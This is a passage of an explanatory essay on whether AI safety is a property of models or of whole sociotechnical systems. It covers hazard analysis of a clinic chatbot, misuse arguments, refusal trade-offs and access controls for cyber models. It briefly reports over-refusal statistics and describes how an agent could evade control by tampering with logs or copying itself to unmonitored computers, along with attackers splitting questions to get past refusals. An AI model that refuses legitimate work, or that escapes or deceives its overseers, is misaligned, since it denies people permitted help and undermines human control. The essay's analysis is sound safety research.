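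### Reliability is a different property

Reliability is how consistently a part does what it is supposed to do. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that people working on AI safety keep mistaking reliability for safety, and he gives two counterexamples. Facial recognition has become more accurate and reliable, which makes it more harmful when someone uses it to marginalize a group of people. The AI models that forecast weather for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews update the forecasts with real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

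Both cases show that a system can have one property without the other, but they are weaker objections to model testing than they may seem. Airlines can cope with wrong forecasts partly because forecasters have measured the typical error, which crews need to know to decide how much spare fuel to carry. In Dobbe's example, facial recognition does harm because its user intends harm, and dangerous-capability evaluations start from the same assumption. A test of how accurately the software recognizes faces would be quite informative about what such a user could do with it.

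### A hazard analysis of the medical chatbot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards, starts from the outcomes to avoid and works back towards the parts of the system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists problems it helps to anticipate, including human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. The chatbot analysis below is an illustration, and a real one would draw on the clinic's staff, patients and records.

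Analysts first list the losses, meaning the outcomes the people involved want to avoid. For the chatbot, these might be a patient's death or serious injury, or a stranger reading a patient's records. They then draw a boundary around what the designers and managers can influence. The company and the clinic can change the chatbot's instructions, the nurse's workload and the rule about who sees an answer first, but not a patient's kidney disease.

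A hazard is a state inside that boundary which will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A patient following dosing advice that is unsafe for them is a hazard, but a model's 4% error rate on dosing questions is not, because it describes only one part of the system and doesn't establish whether any patient is in danger. Dobbe likes this definition because it focuses on states the system should never be in, which gives designers more ways to remove them. They could make the model more accurate, or they could stop the chatbot from discussing doses and send those questions to a pharmacist.

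Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as that no patient may follow unsafe dosing advice. If a patient does start following such advice, a second constraint requires someone to notice and correct it in time.

The next step is to diagram the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) allows a controller to be a person, a team, a computer program or an agent built on a language model. In the chatbot's case, the regulator sets rules for the company, the company sets the chatbot's instructions, the nurse approves or blocks answers, and the chatbot advises the patient. Information travels the other way, through the symptoms patients describe, the nurse's corrections and the company's incident reports.

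Every controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a picture of what it controls. Dobbe, following Leveson, writes that accidents often happen when this picture doesn't match reality. The chatbot's picture of a patient comes from what the patient has typed. If a woman doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the chatbot can give an answer that is correct for the question she typed, and that a benchmark would mark as correct, but that is dangerous for her.

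Dobbe applies the same idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities, who had used an automated risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and some families lost their homes. The process did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family and had no safeguards to prevent one.

Analysts then identify unsafe control actions by asking how each instruction or intervention in the diagram could create a hazard. There are four standard ways, shown here for one of the chatbot's actions, advising a patient to get emergency care.

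| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | A patient describes a stroke in vague words, and the chatbot suggests rest |
| It is wrong for the situation | The chatbot tells a patient who is about to faint to drive to hospital |
| It comes at the wrong time | The chatbot asks twelve questions before telling a stroke patient to call an ambulance |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The chatbot withdraws its advice when the patient mentions that the chest pain has eased |

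Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, divide each entry into five parts: the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the situation, and the resulting hazard. For example, a nurse (controller) fails (how it goes wrong) to block an answer (action) about a patient whose records show kidney disease (situation), and the patient follows unsafe dosing advice (hazard).

The last step is to identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why someone would act unsafely. The nurse might read a conversation from a queue an hour after the patient has taken the pills. The company might have replaced the model overnight, while the nurse is still watching for the old model's mistakes. Or the nurse might read the chatbot's confident explanation before opening the patient's records, and then look only for confirmation.

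Kroll and colleagues describe a nurse whose job has become catching a chatbot's errors and who is blamed when it recommends a medicine that a patient shouldn't take. They argue that a human backup to automation is generally ineffective, because people who aren't in active control become complacent and lose track of what is happening. They cite the 2018 case in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Dobbe notes that US accident investigators identified the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency.

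When the designers find a scenario, they change the control structure and repeat the analysis. They might add software that checks every dose against a reference table, and then they would have to ask how that software could cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a validation step that suppresses correct answers as an example of an unsafe control action.

Testers could find all four problems in the table by running scripted conversations with the chatbot, without any patients. The queue, the overnight replacement and the nurse's habits would never show up in such a test. However, the analysis lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely each problem is, and two teams of analysts would probably produce different lists. A company deciding whether to release the chatbot would still need to know how often it tells stroke patients to rest, which only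 testing can measure.

### How the argument reached AI

Objections of this kind entered machine learning through research on fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Selbst, boyd and colleagues, described five mistakes that it called abstraction traps. Computer scientists abstract when they isolate a piece of a problem to work on it, and each trap is a way of losing something important by doing so. The framing trap is leaving out the people who act on a model's output. Designers might check a clinic chatbot's advice for bias, but ignore nurses who follow it for some patients and overrule it for others. The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it wasn't designed for. The formalism trap is assuming that a formula captures a contested idea such as fairness. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how the tool changes the organization around it. The solutionism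 trap is forgetting that the best answer may not be technology, and that the clinic might do better to hire a second nurse.

Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness and did not claim to have a theory of accidents. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe connected this work to safety in their 2020 response to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda that focused on how a learning system can go wrong internally. Dobbe's 2022 chapter repeats their example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can remove measurable bias from the predictions, but officers with biased habits will still make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods. Those arrests become data for the next version of the software, and the bias returns. No adjustment to the model prevents this, because the feedback loop includes the officers' behaviour.

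The 2022 chapter set out seven lessons from Leveson's work. Apart from those on reliability, requirements and human error, the most relevant one for AI is that systems drift towards greater danger over time, usually under pressure to cut costs. A test before release can't detect drift that starts afterwards. In February 2025 Dobbe used these lessons to criticise the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. He objected that it defined a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, but not users, and that it defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He argued that these definitions obscure other remedies, including training requirements, work procedures and bans.

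Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) applied the argument to current testing in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only predefined, known risks and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they did so.

Yu and colleagues suggest converting a test score into an estimate of exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Suppose the chatbot refuses 98% of requests for dangerous crash diets and the same share of requests for help with forging prescriptions. If the first request turns up in one conversation out of 20 and the second in one out of 10,000, then a million conversations contain about 1,000 failures of the first kind and two of the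 second, despite the identical test scores. The calculation leaves out how bad each failure is, which Yu and colleagues want evaluators to grade separately. It also depends on how often users make each request, which cannot be learned by testing the model.

Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to adopt probabilistic risk assessment, an established engineering practice that estimates how likely and how severe each bad event is. This fits awkwardly with another of Leveson's lessons, that there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilities. Kroll and colleagues complain that organizations multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and then ignore the danger. Safety engineers broadly agree that benchmark scores don't measure safety, but they disagree about what to use instead.

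Kroll and colleagues state categorically that safety depends on the whole system of people, organizations and technology. But they also say that component tests of bias, robustness and alignment are necessary, and that they don't want to dismiss technical work. Their argument, one of the most forceful recent statements of the engineers' case, therefore supports only the weak form of the critique.

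### A model with no fixed setting

In traditional safety engineering, which McDermid and colleagues call "downstream", engineers choose protections to suit the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person, while in a factory the main protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. A general-purpose model has no single setting, since the same network might be used to advise patients, write software and plan a ship's route.

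Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that engineers should derive requirements from the setting and pass them down to the parts, which they can't do for a part meant for any setting. He also cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits like those steel places on a bridge builder, so designers keep adding complexity until nobody understands the result. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer simpler models built for the purpose.

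Shevlane and colleagues drew the opposite policy conclusion from the same fact, because the model is the one thing all its uses share. McDermid and colleagues call developers' focus on capabilities unsurprising, given how general the technology is.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to because they serve different decisions. A clinic manager wants to know whether the chatbot is safe in the clinic, and Dobbe is right that nobody can tell by studying the model alone. A developer has to decide whether to release a model at all, and can't wait for a hazard analysis of every product that might later use it. The developer can accept Dobbe's point and never call the model safe, but still withhold it after a bad test result.

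Engineers have a procedure for parts that go into many products. A standard for cars allows a supplier to analyse a "safety element out of context", meaning a part considered apart from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues find this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that might go on each wheel, on the rear axle with one more for each front wheel, or only at the rear. Covering all the variations was more complex than analysing one actual car. If a motor with a few possible layouts is this hard to analyse, a complete analysis of a general-purpose model is out of reach, but a partial one may be possible. A developer could state that the model's answers about drug doses are acceptable for adults, in English, with a pharmacist checking them, and leave each buyer to confirm that those conditions hold.

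### Hazards that start in the model

Some dangers come from a component itself, whatever system it is used in. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted patients' costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the US spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how sick they were. Any hospital that allocated care by its scores would have made the same error.

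Kroll and colleagues classify this as a failure of risk perception by the organization, because the developers were worried about bias and still missed it. Someone could also measure the flaw in the model itself, by comparing its scores with patients' actual health. But they would know to make that comparison only if they knew that hospitals would use the scores to allocate care, since the same model would have been fine for forecasting a budget.

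Safety engineers' own methods also depend on facts about a system's parts. McDermid and colleagues stress common mode failures, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose the company adds a second model to check the chatbot's doses, and each model misses one wrong dose in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one wrong dose in 10,000 gets past both. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, the second catches nothing, and one in 100 still gets through. McDermid and colleagues raise this concern about plans to use one AI to check that another is safe. Testing both models is the only way to find out whether they fail together.

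Test results could also supply prompts for the hazard analysis. In an established method called HAZOP, engineers examine each flow in a plant using prompts such as "omission" (it doesn't come when intended), "too much" and "other than" (the wrong substance). McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers could supply a similar list of ways general-purpose models tend to go wrong, for engineers in each field to interpret. One candidate for the list is that a model performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training. A carmaker would ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to matter, and the clinic might ask whether the chatbot understands patients who describe symptoms in a regional dialect. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it needs research.

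### A part that acts

The third step of the argument treats a model as one part of a larger system, like a valve in a plant. This is harder to accept for a model that writes and runs its own code, pursues a goal over many hours and responds to obstacles, because such a model might look for ways around the other parts.

Mylius's list of controllers contains part of the engineers' answer. In STPA, a part of a system can both control and be controlled, so the diagram can show an agent in both roles. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws such a diagram for an imaginary AI company that lets a coding agent change its software. The agent controls the code, a software engineer controls the agent, and a safety team oversees both. One unsafe control action is that the safety team orders the agent to stop only after it has done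 damage. The order might be late because the warning sat in a queue or the decision needed several approvals, and testing the agent would not reveal this delay.

Carlucci and colleagues used a second method to look for danger in ordinary work where nothing has failed. They describe a company that gradually relaxes its permissions, alert settings and review rules, each time for a sensible reason, until problems that one safeguard would once have caught get past all of them. They also found gaps in how published safety policies assign responsibility. For example, the policies named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could cut it back.

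These findings are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and acknowledge that they don't know whether any of the patterns occur in practice. They used language models to generate some of the candidate scenarios, which people then reviewed. The claim that tests of the model alone would have missed these problems is true almost by definition, since the problems concern the company.

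They state the most serious limitation themselves. Their second method assumes that trouble comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions, and an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would violate that assumption. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's best-known book, *Engineering a Safer World*, develops the objection from within system safety. Its author, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, accepts that safety is a property of systems but argues that an AI can "act back" on any level of the structure meant to control it. It could tamper with the logs that its operators read, copy itself to unmonitored computers, or influence the politicians who write the rules. The problem then resembles security engineering, where the designer faces an opponent.

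The clinic can draw its control structure without knowing much about the chatbot's capabilities, as long as the chatbot only answers questions. With an agent that might rewrite its own logs, whether an arrow in the diagram represents real control depends on the agent's capabilities and inclinations. Only tests of the model, alone or with its tools, can establish its capabilities, and they provide much of the evidence about its inclinations. The system-level analysis still applies, but it needs dangerous-capability evaluations as an input. Carlucci and colleagues seem to agree, since one of their hazards is that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities. A company can't tell whether it has that problem without measuring those capabilities.

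Not everyone in the field takes the argument this far. Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when these draw attention away from harm in specific, real systems. They give good reasons to doubt that AI needs an entirely new theory of safety, but less reason to think that a control structure designed for parts that don't resist it will work for one that might. The essay raises that worry using Leveson's own concepts.

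### Joining upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues try to fit both kinds of evidence into one safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Their outline has four linked modules. The first covers the balance of benefits, risks and fairness for the people affected. The second covers the wider system and its protections, including human oversight. The third covers a model trained for a specific purpose. The fourth covers the general-purpose model, with evidence from capability evaluations and adversarial testing. For the medical chatbot, the model's developer would contribute the fourth module, while the company and the clinic would be best placed to write the others.

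The proposal is a sketch, and joining the modules will be hard. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attempts to get past a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time in some tests. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a model is acceptable depends on the context of use, which developers' frameworks mostly omit. In the clinic, a 30% success rate might be tolerable if patients were only tricking the chatbot into writing rude poems, which harm nobody, but a 30% rate of wrong doses with no pharmacist to check them would not be.

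A safety case also needs someone in charge of the system. Dobbe recommends drawing the boundary of an analysis around conditions that designers have some control over, and assigning the rest to institutions such as regulators. That suits a clinic, a car or a power station. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack also assembles a system, with its own tools and purpose, but won't analyse its hazards or submit a safety case. The model's developer may be the last party with both a duty to prevent the harm and a chance to examine the model.

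## Whether misuse can be judged from the model alone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a developer can prevent misuse by examining its model. Their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model lacks the information needed to tell whether somebody is misusing it. Misuse here includes fraud, weapons and students submitting homework written by a chatbot. They think the argument also applies to bias and accidents, though less strongly. They exclude wrong medical or legal advice, where they say studying the model makes sense.

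### The argument

Suppose two people both ask a chatbot for an email telling a colleague that a deadline has moved and the new schedule is attached. One attaches a schedule and the other attaches malware. The text of the two emails is identical, which supports the essay's first premise that whether a chatbot's output does harm depends on something outside the request.

The second premise is that the model doesn't have these outside facts. It receives the request for an email, but not the attachment or the sender's plans. An honest user might explain the purpose, but an attacker can say nothing or lie.

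Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model cannot sort harmful requests from harmless ones. Any rule it follows for refusing requests will let some attackers through and turn away some innocent people. They treat jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, as a separate problem that developers may be able to fix. An attacker who asks for a polite email about a deadline hasn't broken any rule, so stricter enforcement would not stop them.

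They also conclude that red teamers, or adversarial testers, who ask whether a model can be misused will always find that it can, because any useful model can help somebody do something bad.

The argument is convincing for a single request that gives no hint of its purpose. But the second conclusion is less damaging to dangerous-capability evaluations than it sounds, because these test whether a model can help with a particular severe harm, and they can show that it can't. A model that can't tell one requester from another might still distinguish types of request. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious its mistakes are, which varies a lot between the essay's examples.

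### Phishing, pathogens and disinformation

The argument best fits phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or file. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a person. The text is an ordinary email, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites can better stop the attack because they can be used to check the link.

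The example is weaker when one AI agent does the whole job. Someone who asks an agent to research the target, write the email and build the page behind the link gives the agent most of the missing context. An attacker can still split the work between separate conversations or models, but that takes more effort and loses some of the benefit of using an agent.

The essay's argument about pathogens relies on facts about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure that a model couldn't help an attacker, its developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests.

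That is a very high standard. A developer could reduce the danger by refusing only the most specialized requests, even if attackers still got some help. The claim about the internet also needs regular rechecking. Two studies from early 2024 found no significant advantage for people with a language model over people with internet access alone, but by May 2025 Anthropic's trials had found a substantial gain for people using Claude Opus 4.

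For disinformation, Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards, so a rule against falsehoods would miss much of the harm. But accurate summaries are easy to find elsewhere, so the example does little to show that the model makes disinformation worse. A bot that argues politics with people for weeks would be more worrying, and its operator would leave a long record that the company running the model could examine.

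### An exception and a withdrawn example

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs are harmful however they are used. Their main example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they consider it important to train models to refuse requests for it. They also cite models reproducing copyrighted text they have memorized. The first premise fails in these cases because the harm is in the output itself.

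Child abuse material is the clearest case for treating safety as a property of the model, but developers can't use the normal tests for it because intentionally generating it is illegal. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that preventing this material requires new approaches to AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception to their rule. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate imagery. In a footnote, they now call the case an excellent example of the rule. But they say that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, which many developers make, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify.

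This footnote makes a large concession by accepting that a developer can have good reason to build a refusal into a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as long as the refusal doesn't burden innocent users too much.

Cullen O'Keefe defends roughly that position in his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024). He thinks the essay makes some important points and some incorrect ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept building refusals into the model for nude images and child abuse material, so they and O'Keefe mostly disagree about where defences against misuse should go by default. They hold that these defences must *primarily* be outside the model, while O'Keefe thinks finding the best place for them takes skill and careful consideration each time.

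### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

The first of the essay's four recommendations is to place defences where attackers put a model's output to use, such as email inboxes and social media platforms. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this imposes a large burden on the rest of society. For example, any video might now be AI-generated, so everyone has to change how they judge whether a video is real. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, but say that no legal tool exists to make them.

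They also want red teaming to serve as early warning. Testers would find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, for example whether AI can carry out a complex cyberattack from beginning to end, instead of trying to certify that nobody can misuse a model. They would give the results to people who can prepare defences.

Outsiders should lead this work because developers have little incentive to look for dangers they can't fix. If testers get a model to write something dangerous, the developer can train it to refuse and avoid bad press. But a developer that builds the most powerful hacking pipeline it can may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers are better off not finding out. They warn that outsiders can be biased too, since a small number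 of effective altruism organizations funded much of the early evidence on AI and biological weapons.

### Marginal risk

The remaining recommendation is to judge a model only by the danger it adds, called its marginal risk. The method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers including Narayanan. They developed it for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download.

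An analysis of the misuse risk from open models has six steps. Analysts name the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. They describe how much of this harm happens without open models, and which defences already exist. Then they look for evidence that open models add to the harm, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that six of the studies were incomplete. One study, for instance, had found that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already public.

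In one of the two cases they examined, sexual images made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000, but open models let non-experts make images of specific people on a phone or laptop. Users can easily bypass any safeguards in an open model, and nobody can recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against the distribution of specially adapted models and of the images themselves.

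The researchers judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding security flaws in software. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. Their judgement depended on the stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

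That assumption looked much less secure two years later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The model also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Mythos isn't an open model, so this doesn't contradict the 2024 judgement, but a finding of low marginal risk can quickly become outdated.

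Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release the model. It also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When refusal is worth its false alarms

The footnote about nude images compares the costs of two mistakes, helping an attacker and turning away an innocent person. A simple formula shows when the comparison favours refusal. Refusing a type of request is worthwhile when

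m × d > l × c

where m is the number of malicious requests, d is the expected loss that the model adds by answering one of them, l is the number of legitimate requests, and c is the cost of refusing one of those. If attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, d is zero, so d is the marginal risk of a single answer. All the numbers below are invented, and money stands in for every kind of harm.

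| Type of request | Malicious requests (m) | Loss added by answering one (d) | Legitimate requests (l) | Cost of refusing one (c) | Loss prevented by refusing | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work email | 1,000 | $50 | 1,000,000 | $1 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| General question about growing cells | 2 | $10,000 | 1,000,000 | $5 | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Detailed guidance on a dangerous pathogen | 2 | $100 million | 10,000 | $500 | $200 million | $5 million |

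For the emails, refusal costs 20 times as much as it saves, which agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. The two biology rows have the same number of attackers and the same total cost of false alarms, but they lead to opposite conclusions because the model's help adds a different amount of expected loss. In the last row, it raises the chance of an outbreak costing $1 trillion by one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 million in the row above.

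The rarity of legitimate requests also matters. Refusing a specialist does a hundred times as much harm as refusing someone with a general question, but only 10,000 specialists ask. If more than 400,000 did, the false alarms would do more harm than refusal prevents.

A model can also be worth training to refuse even if it often fails to prevent misuse. Some attackers will get past refusals with a jailbreak or by splitting their question into harmless-looking parts. In the last row, refusal would still be worthwhile if it stopped one attacker in 40.

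This calculation is weak because nobody knows d, the amount by which answering raises the chance of an outbreak. In the last row, refusal stops being worthwhile if d is less than one in 400,000. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that the hard parts of making a weapon are elsewhere, they are in effect claiming that d is very small. The argument about missing context can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on facts about laboratories and attackers. Uplift trials are one way to investigate it.

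A developer also cannot determine m or l from the model alone. The formula therefore supports both Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on facts about the world and O'Keefe's view that changing the model is sometimes the best response.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Others are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the harm would be small or the benefit to everyone else large. Claude can explain which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, since most people who ask are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step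 instructions for making a dangerous gas.

The constitution also says that Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves, and that it need not act as the last line of defence because other safeguards exist. Anthropic agrees with the 2024 essay on both points. But it absolutely prohibits Claude from helping with biological weapons, even though it accepts that a person asking may well be doing vaccine research.

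Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, also want hard limits that hold in any context, such as a limit on detailed guidance for making human pathogens more lethal. They don't expect training alone to enforce such limits. Training a model to refuse tends to hide an ability without removing it, and removing dangerous material from the training data works only if developers find nearly all of it. They therefore recommend combining controls on the data, the model and the surrounding software.

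### How well models judge requests

Since 2024, developers have partly stopped asking models to guess what a user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to limit its answers according to how dangerous they would be, penalizing unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewarding helpfulness within those limits. In OpenAI's own comparison with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and its remaining failures were less severe. The method assumes that intent is hidden, but still relies on the model to limit the harm.

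*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently between versions or changed their response after a minor rewording.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured false alarms directly, using 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in which people defended computers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests with the same meaning but without such words. Stating that the work was authorized didn't remove the difference. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that models would behave like overzealous censors. No attackers took part, so the study can't show whether the refusals were worthwhile.

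Some of these errors come from poor judgement, which better training could improve. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes deciding whether to refuse a request based on what it would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users make it. These criteria are close to the terms of the formula above, and a developer could write them into a policy. The framework still can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who makes the same request.

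### Finding out who is asking

Analysts can learn more by looking at everything an account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be much easier than making a model judge each request, because an account may have made hundreds of requests. An attack that has already happened is also evidence of what the user intended. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, though in 2024 they saw little evidence about how well such monitoring worked. Anthropic now uses "hierarchical summarization", which condenses large numbers of conversations so that staff can look for patterns of harm while protecting users' privacy.

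Monitoring supports the case for defences outside the model, but it works best when harm takes many requests. It would probably catch a phishing campaign before the campaign finished. With a pathogen, a single answer could be enough to enable harm, and suspending the account afterwards would not undo it.

Another way is to check users before they ask. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, notes that refusal training and filters already rely on context, but that this context comes from text the user wrote and could have made up. A confirmed job at a research institute is much harder to fake. Under his proposal, software would sort a model's answers into categories, such as advanced virology, and release sensitive ones only to people with the right credentials. This would also catch an attacker who splits a dangerous question into routine technical ones, because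 each answer would still belong to the restricted category. Wybitul hasn't tested the scheme, and he expects problems with privacy, unequal access and harmless requests that the software misclassifies.

The formula shows why credentials could help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95,000 defenders and 5,000 attackers ask for help testing a security flaw. Each attacker the model helps causes a loss of $2,000, and each defender it refuses loses $200. Answering everyone costs $10 million and refusing everyone costs $19 million. Now suppose the developer serves only verified users, 76,000 defenders spend $10 each to get verified, and 100 attackers slip through. Verification costs $760,000, the 100 attackers cause $200,000 in losses, and the 19,000 unverified defenders lose $3.8 million. The total is $4.76 million, less than half the cost of answering everyone. The advantage disappears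 if about 2,700 attackers get verified.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI wrote that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, signals of trust and level of access. It announced that it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Defenders in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests. OpenAI also said that it might limit access where it can't see how customers use the model, which is consistent with the idea that judging misuse requires facts from outside the request.

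In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026), OpenAI reported how often its models completed advanced cybersecurity requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% with the usual filters. OpenAI removed those filters for approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue, and the rate rose only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available in the stricter Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0%. So nearly all the refusals came from the model's training rather than the filters. OpenAI checks who users are, but acts on the result by giving different people differently trained models. The figures come from an internal test of compliance, so they don't show how much harm the refusals or the identity checks prevent.

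### Restricted release of cyber models

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Mythos. It kept the model from the public and gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to give them time to strengthen their software. This resembles the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, in which a discovery about a model prompts work on defences elsewhere. But they had expected developers to avoid looking for dangers they couldn't prevent, whereas Anthropic looked and announced what it found. Anthropic could restrict the release, an option their essay didn't consider, and publicity about a powerful model may also be good for business.

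The decision also supports O'Keefe, because Anthropic based it on a capability of the model itself. The company didn't need to know which attackers would use Mythos, or against whom, to conclude that public release was too dangerous.

OpenAI considers both what a model can do and who will use it. In August 2026 it postponed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had judged to be one level lower, to vetted defenders. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's framework governs capability but not who gets access. The release of GPT-5.6-Cyber depended on both the capability test and the vetting. If the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's title, "AI safety is not a model property", is taken strictly, it is hard to explain why the capability test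 should count. But a developer that relied only on capability tests would have had no reason to vet its customers.

Restricting access makes defenders' work harder. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that security experts generally prefer everyone having offensive tools to only attackers having them. Limiting access to 50 large organizations leaves out most of the people who defend computers, such as a hospital's IT staff. OpenAI says that it isn't practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, although its own programme still requires approval.

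All of these controls depend on a company running the model on computers it controls. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model can't see what people do with it or take it back, and that users can remove refusals with further training. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open release might be only slightly less safe than closed release if most defences are outside the model. That is plausible for phishing, because an email scanner works the same way whoever wrote the email. It is much less plausible for advanced cyber tools if verified accounts are important to the defence, since someone who downloads a model doesn't need an account.

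## What a capability test can rule out

A developer that lets anyone download a model gives up accounts, filters and monitoring, so it has to consider what the model could do in anybody's hands. A capability test can sometimes show that the model couldn't cause a particular harm whoever used it, and this is the best reply to the sociotechnical critique. To do harm, an attacker needs an opportunity, a tool that can do the job, and a gap in the defences. If a model can't do the job even when testers push it as hard as any attacker would, no user or setting can make it dangerous in that way.

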